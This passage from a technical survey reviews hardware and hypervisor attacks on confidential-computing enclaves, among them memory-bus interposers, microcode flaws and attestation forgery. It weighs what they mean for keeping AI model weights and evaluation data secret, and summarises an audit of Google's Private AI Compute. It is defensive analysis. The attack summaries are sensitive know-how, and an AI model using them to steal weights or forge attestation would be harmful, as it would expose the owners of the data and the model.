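Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, appeared about a month before TEE.fail and worked on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5. The difference matters because the newest Intel and AMD enclaves, on which Nvidia's GPU protection relies, run on DDR5 machines, according to the TEE.fail researchers quoted in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. A server with the running example's Blackwell GPUs would normally use DDR5.

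WireTap, like TEE.fail, only observes memory signals, and several of the same people developed both. Battering RAM changes the signals so that a request for one memory address reaches the contents of another. Intel acknowledges that this let the attacker read and write SGX's protected memory at will, and that either WireTap or Battering RAM could expose SGX attestation keys. The Battering RAM device cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, the university that led the work. Intel recommends an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors as additional protection against Battering RAM's method, but does not offer it as a defence against WireTap, which does not alter the signals.

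Some of the same researchers disclosed an attack on DDR5 servers in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small board that drops chosen writes to memory. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. This resembles the replayed page of test results that SEV-SNP's ownership table is meant to stop, but the table does not stop DDRop because it controls what the hypervisor writes, and DDRop acts on the wires.

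On Intel TDX, the researchers used DDRop to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200 and reports that no simple software patch is possible. The attacker needs control of the host's software and brief physical access to the machine. DDRop's board takes minutes to install and runs at full speed, whereas earlier devices for attacking DDR5 memory were bulky and forced the memory to run slowly, which somebody might notice.

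### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would provide no mitigation for TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP is not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel took the same position, and both companies repeated it for DDRop. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

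The chip makers published this exclusion years before the attacks. But many customers buy enclaves because they don't want to trust the host, and the host has physical access to the machine. How much the exclusion matters in practice depends on who holds the machine.

A developer that holds the enclave hardware could attach a device and take the contractor's dataset or test questions, or forge an attestation report and send the contractor an invented score. A developer whose product launch depends on the score has a reason to try. When the developer holds the hardware, the contractor should therefore treat attestation as the developer's own assurance, backed by some technical obstacles to cheating.

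If the contractor holds the machine, the weights are at risk, because the equipment for an attack costs a few hundred dollars, far less than the weights are worth. A developer should send weights to an enclave on the contractor's premises only if it would also send them to the contractor without an enclave.

When a cloud company hosts the server, neither party can open it, and excluding physical attacks is more reasonable. The company would lose a lot of business if customers caught it attaching devices to their machines. KU Leuven points out that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could still get access. That risk may be acceptable for a hospital's adapter but not for weights that a foreign intelligence service wants.

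The 2026 test of Gemini falls between these cases, because Google was both the developer and the cloud company, and the machine used Intel TDX. Google as an organisation could therefore have attacked the machine physically, though nothing suggests that it did. When the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, the news site The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory.

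### Attacks through the host's software

Chip makers accept that an enclave should withstand a hostile hypervisor, so they normally try to fix the flaws that such attacks exploit. These attacks are also more convenient for the host than physical attacks, because it can run them on many machines without sending anyone into the data centre.

CacheWarp, an attack disclosed in 2023, made SEV-SNP virtual machines lose recent changes to their memory and continue with older values. For example, if a login program starts with a value that means "success" and changes it after a wrong password, an attacker who discards that change can log in. AMD fixed the affected processor generation with an update to its microcode, the built-in instructions that control how a processor carries out each command.

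AMD processors are supposed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed, but Google's researchers found that the signature check used an unsuitable hash function. The flaw is listed in a public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2024-56161. It let someone with administrator control of the host load altered microcode and change how the processor running the enclave behaved. AMD released new microcode and firmware in early 2025, but a verifier still has to reject machines that lack these updates.

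HyperTheft (2024) comes closest to the developer's main fear because it recovers model weights. The hypervisor on AMD servers of that time could not decrypt an enclave's memory but could read the encrypted data, and because the encryption was deterministic, it could again see which values repeated. HyperTheft used the patterns left by a running neural network to produce weights that behaved like the originals. The networks were far smaller than today's language models and ran on the CPU. A model that runs on a GPU should leave much less of this trace, and Ciphertext Hiding now stops the hypervisor from reading an enclave's encrypted memory on AMD's newest servers.

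The contractor's questions can also leak without any decryption. In 2026, researchers reconstructed prompts word for word from a language model in a TDX machine. They used the hypervisor to track which parts of memory the model's tokeniser accessed as it looked up each word in its table. The parties could prevent this leak with a tokeniser that reads the whole table for every lookup, as a program under MPC would have to, but it would be slower.

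Several recent attacks on AMD servers interfere with startup, before the protections are in place. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes two earlier ones. RMPocalypse tampered with the page-ownership table during a gap in coordination between the main cores and the Secure Processor, and Fabricked changed the routing of data inside the chip. *Mior* (2026) also attacks the routing, so that the Secure Processor sets up the table on a device the attacker controls instead of in memory. The Secure Processor's checks pass, but the real table is never prepared. The hypervisor can then read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

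Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the server. Skyfall, disclosed the same week, requires control of only the hypervisor but does not let the attacker change memory or fake an attestation report. An outside hacker might struggle to gain control of both, but a cloud company already controls both on every server it owns.

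*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also presents a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's third-generation EPYC processors. Anyone with this secret can calculate the signing key for any firmware version, and can then make a machine running old, vulnerable firmware attest that it runs the latest.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
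| WireTap (2025) | Device on DDR4 memory | Secrecy, SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Device on DDR4 memory | Secrecy, integrity, SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Device on DDR5 memory, control of the operating system | Secrecy, Intel attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Device on DDR5 memory, control of the host's software | Integrity; on TDX, also secrecy and trust in reports |
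| CacheWarp (2023) | Hypervisor | Integrity, and through it secrecy |
| CVE-2024-56161 (2025) | Administrator control of the host | Potentially all three |
| HyperTheft (2024) | Hypervisor that can read encrypted memory | Secrecy of the weights |
| Mior (2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS | Secrecy, integrity, trust in reports |
| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | Secrecy |
| Root secret of third-generation EPYC (2026) | Software only | Attestation key |

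### Flaws in the enclave's own program, and an outside audit

An attacker may not need a device or a hostile hypervisor to exploit a bug in the program inside the enclave. Anyone who can send the enclave a message might be able to do it. Attestation won't reveal the bug, because it only confirms that the program is the one both sides agreed to. The best protection is for outsiders to read the code, and a review of one large system gives an idea of how much this can achieve.

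Google's Private AI Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. It sends the user's data through a series of enclaves to a model running on Google's own AI chips, and is meant to keep the data from Google's staff. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system, which took ten consultants 100 person-days (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*).

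The reviewers assessed the overall architecture, the code that sets up attested connections, the server that receives users' requests, and a relay that hides users' internet addresses. They also looked at the public log of approved programs, crash reports, and the rules about which other services the system may contact. They did not examine the phone apps or the AMD SEV-SNP platform the system runs on, so the audit provides no evidence about the AMD attacks in the table.

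The reviewers reported eleven issues and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk issues could let an attacker exhaust a server's memory, although the report's opening summary describes the same kind of problem as low risk. The third was a timing issue that could let Google work out who sent a request if only one person connected shortly before it arrived. Google replied that the number of users makes this difficult in practice.

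The reviewers described a weakness in an attestation check, though they did not count it as an issue. A function was supposed to confirm that each successful attestation belonged to the current connection, but it also reported success when there were no successful attestations to check. Other parts of the program should prevent that situation, but the reviewers advised Google to make the function fail in that case. They also noted that the system did not pad its messages, so an observer could tell how long each request and answer was.

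Much of the review depended on Google's help. For example, the consultants could not test the crash reports themselves, so Google shared a screen and crashed three programs while they watched. They reviewed more than 370 connections to other services only lightly, and a malicious program could ignore the rules on those connections. At the time, an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to check which programs were running. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

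Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against dishonest employees, but not against Google "as a whole organization". Google makes the AI chips, runs the machines and operates the central service that checks attestations, so it could approve a modified program that copies users' data. An audit like this would reassure a contractor who fears a rogue administrator at the developer, but one who fears the developer's management would need someone outside the developer to hold the machine and check the attestations.

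### Custody and proof of location

With a neutral host, which Imamura recommends for builds, neither the developer nor the contractor can attach an interposer or take over the hypervisor, so neither can use any of the attacks in the table. The host or a bribed technician could still use them. For especially valuable weights, the parties could rent a whole server in a locked cage, have someone inspect its memory modules, and seal it before the job.

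A server's custody before the job matters as much as its custody during the job. Someone who extracted its attestation key last year can still sign convincing attestation reports from any computer until the chip maker revokes the key. A server with an unknown history is therefore a poor choice, even if it is now kept somewhere secure.

Proof of location lets the two parties check whether they have reached the machine they meant to use. After the TEE.fail disclosure, several services began to accept only processors in known data centres, or only individual processors on an approved list. In Intel's version, the owner of a group of servers identifies their certificates so that a customer can recognise the servers during attestation. These checks stop an attacker who forges reports with the key of an unlisted machine in a workshop, but not one who works in the listed data centre or has stolen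 the key of a listed machine.

The need for such checks became clearer in July 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can divert a connection that combines encryption with attestation, so that the customer checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI features in WhatsApp. The developer and contractor should therefore not rely on the channel-key check alone to identify the machine they are connected to.

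### Firmware versions and revoked keys

Requiring a minimum firmware version stops attacks that the chip maker has patched, such as CacheWarp and the microcode flaw. Each party should set the minimum itself, because a host may delay updates that require restarting thousands of servers. The requirement does not stop interposer attacks, as TEE.fail showed on a fully updated machine. It also fails on third-generation EPYC servers if the attacker has the root secret, so a cautious verifier would reject that whole generation.

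Revocation stops attackers from using attestation keys that the chip maker knows are stolen, provided verifiers check the chip maker's revocation list. But theft is hard to detect. KU Leuven warns that an interposer attack can leave no trace, and a careful thief would use the key rarely and keep the theft secret.

A revoked key also casts doubt on old records, because a thief could use it to sign a backdated build certificate or adapter manifest. If the genuine records were added to a public log when the enclave made them, anyone can check that they existed before the theft, as long as the date of the theft can be established. For records made after that date, the parties would have to repeat the job on another machine.

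### Secrets that cannot be replaced

Revoking a stolen attestation key makes it useless to the thief, because the key has value only while other people accept its signatures. The owner can then move to a machine with another key. But revocation does not undo the theft of any model weights that the key made possible, so it protects only later models. The thief can run the stolen weights on their own computers, get the same answers as from the original model, and duplicate the weights in minutes. The developer cannot switch off these copies and may never learn how many exist.

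The contractor's secrets vary more. If test questions leak, the contractor can write new ones, though this may be expensive and earlier scores may lose their meaning. A patient's diagnosis cannot be replaced and may stay sensitive for longer than the model stays useful.

The parties can limit the damage by using secrets that expire. If the enclave creates new connection keys for each session and then erases them, someone who recorded the encrypted traffic cannot decrypt it by breaking into the machine later. Private AI Compute works this way. The developer can also encrypt the weights with a different key for each job, so a key stolen during one job cannot decrypt the weights for the next. The contractor can use each set of questions only once.

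These measures work against an attacker who arrives late or needs to watch many sessions. They don't stop someone who has already compromised the machine when the weights arrive, because stolen weights keep their value. The developer can then only limit what it sends, for example by offering an older model whose loss it can tolerate. That may be enough for checking the procedure but not for judging the newest model's risks.

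### Dividing a job between chip makers

With MPC, no single enclave has to hold all the weights. The developer would split them into two secret shares and send one to an Intel enclave and the other to an AMD enclave, each run by a different cloud company. Somebody who broke into one enclave would get only random-looking numbers. This would contain attacks such as HyperTheft and Mior, and an attacker who forged an Intel attestation report would get at most one share.

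Against physical attacks, keeping the two enclaves in different buildings and under different management matters more than using different chip makers. TEE.fail and DDRop affect both Intel and AMD, so a host that held both machines could still attack both by attaching a device to each.

The enclaves would also make MPC more trustworthy, because attestation provides evidence that both sides are following the protocol, which semi-honest security assumes. An attacker who took over one enclave could still falsify the result unless the parties used a slower protocol with malicious security.

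The main objection to splitting the work between independent providers is that it is slow. Even a multiple-choice test of the running example's model would take weeks, not counting the delays between two distant data centres. Anderson and colleagues considered this approach for Private AI Compute and judged it infeasible for the foreseeable future. That seems right for a service that has to answer phone users within seconds, but a developer with a very valuable model and a very short test might accept the wait.

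MPC can already handle some small tasks, such as digital signatures, an example given by Anderson and colleagues. Each of the two enclaves could hold one share of the key that signs the adapter's manifest, and sign only after checking the evidence for itself. A forger would then have to compromise both enclaves. Training would still run at full speed in a single enclave, so the weights would be as exposed as before.
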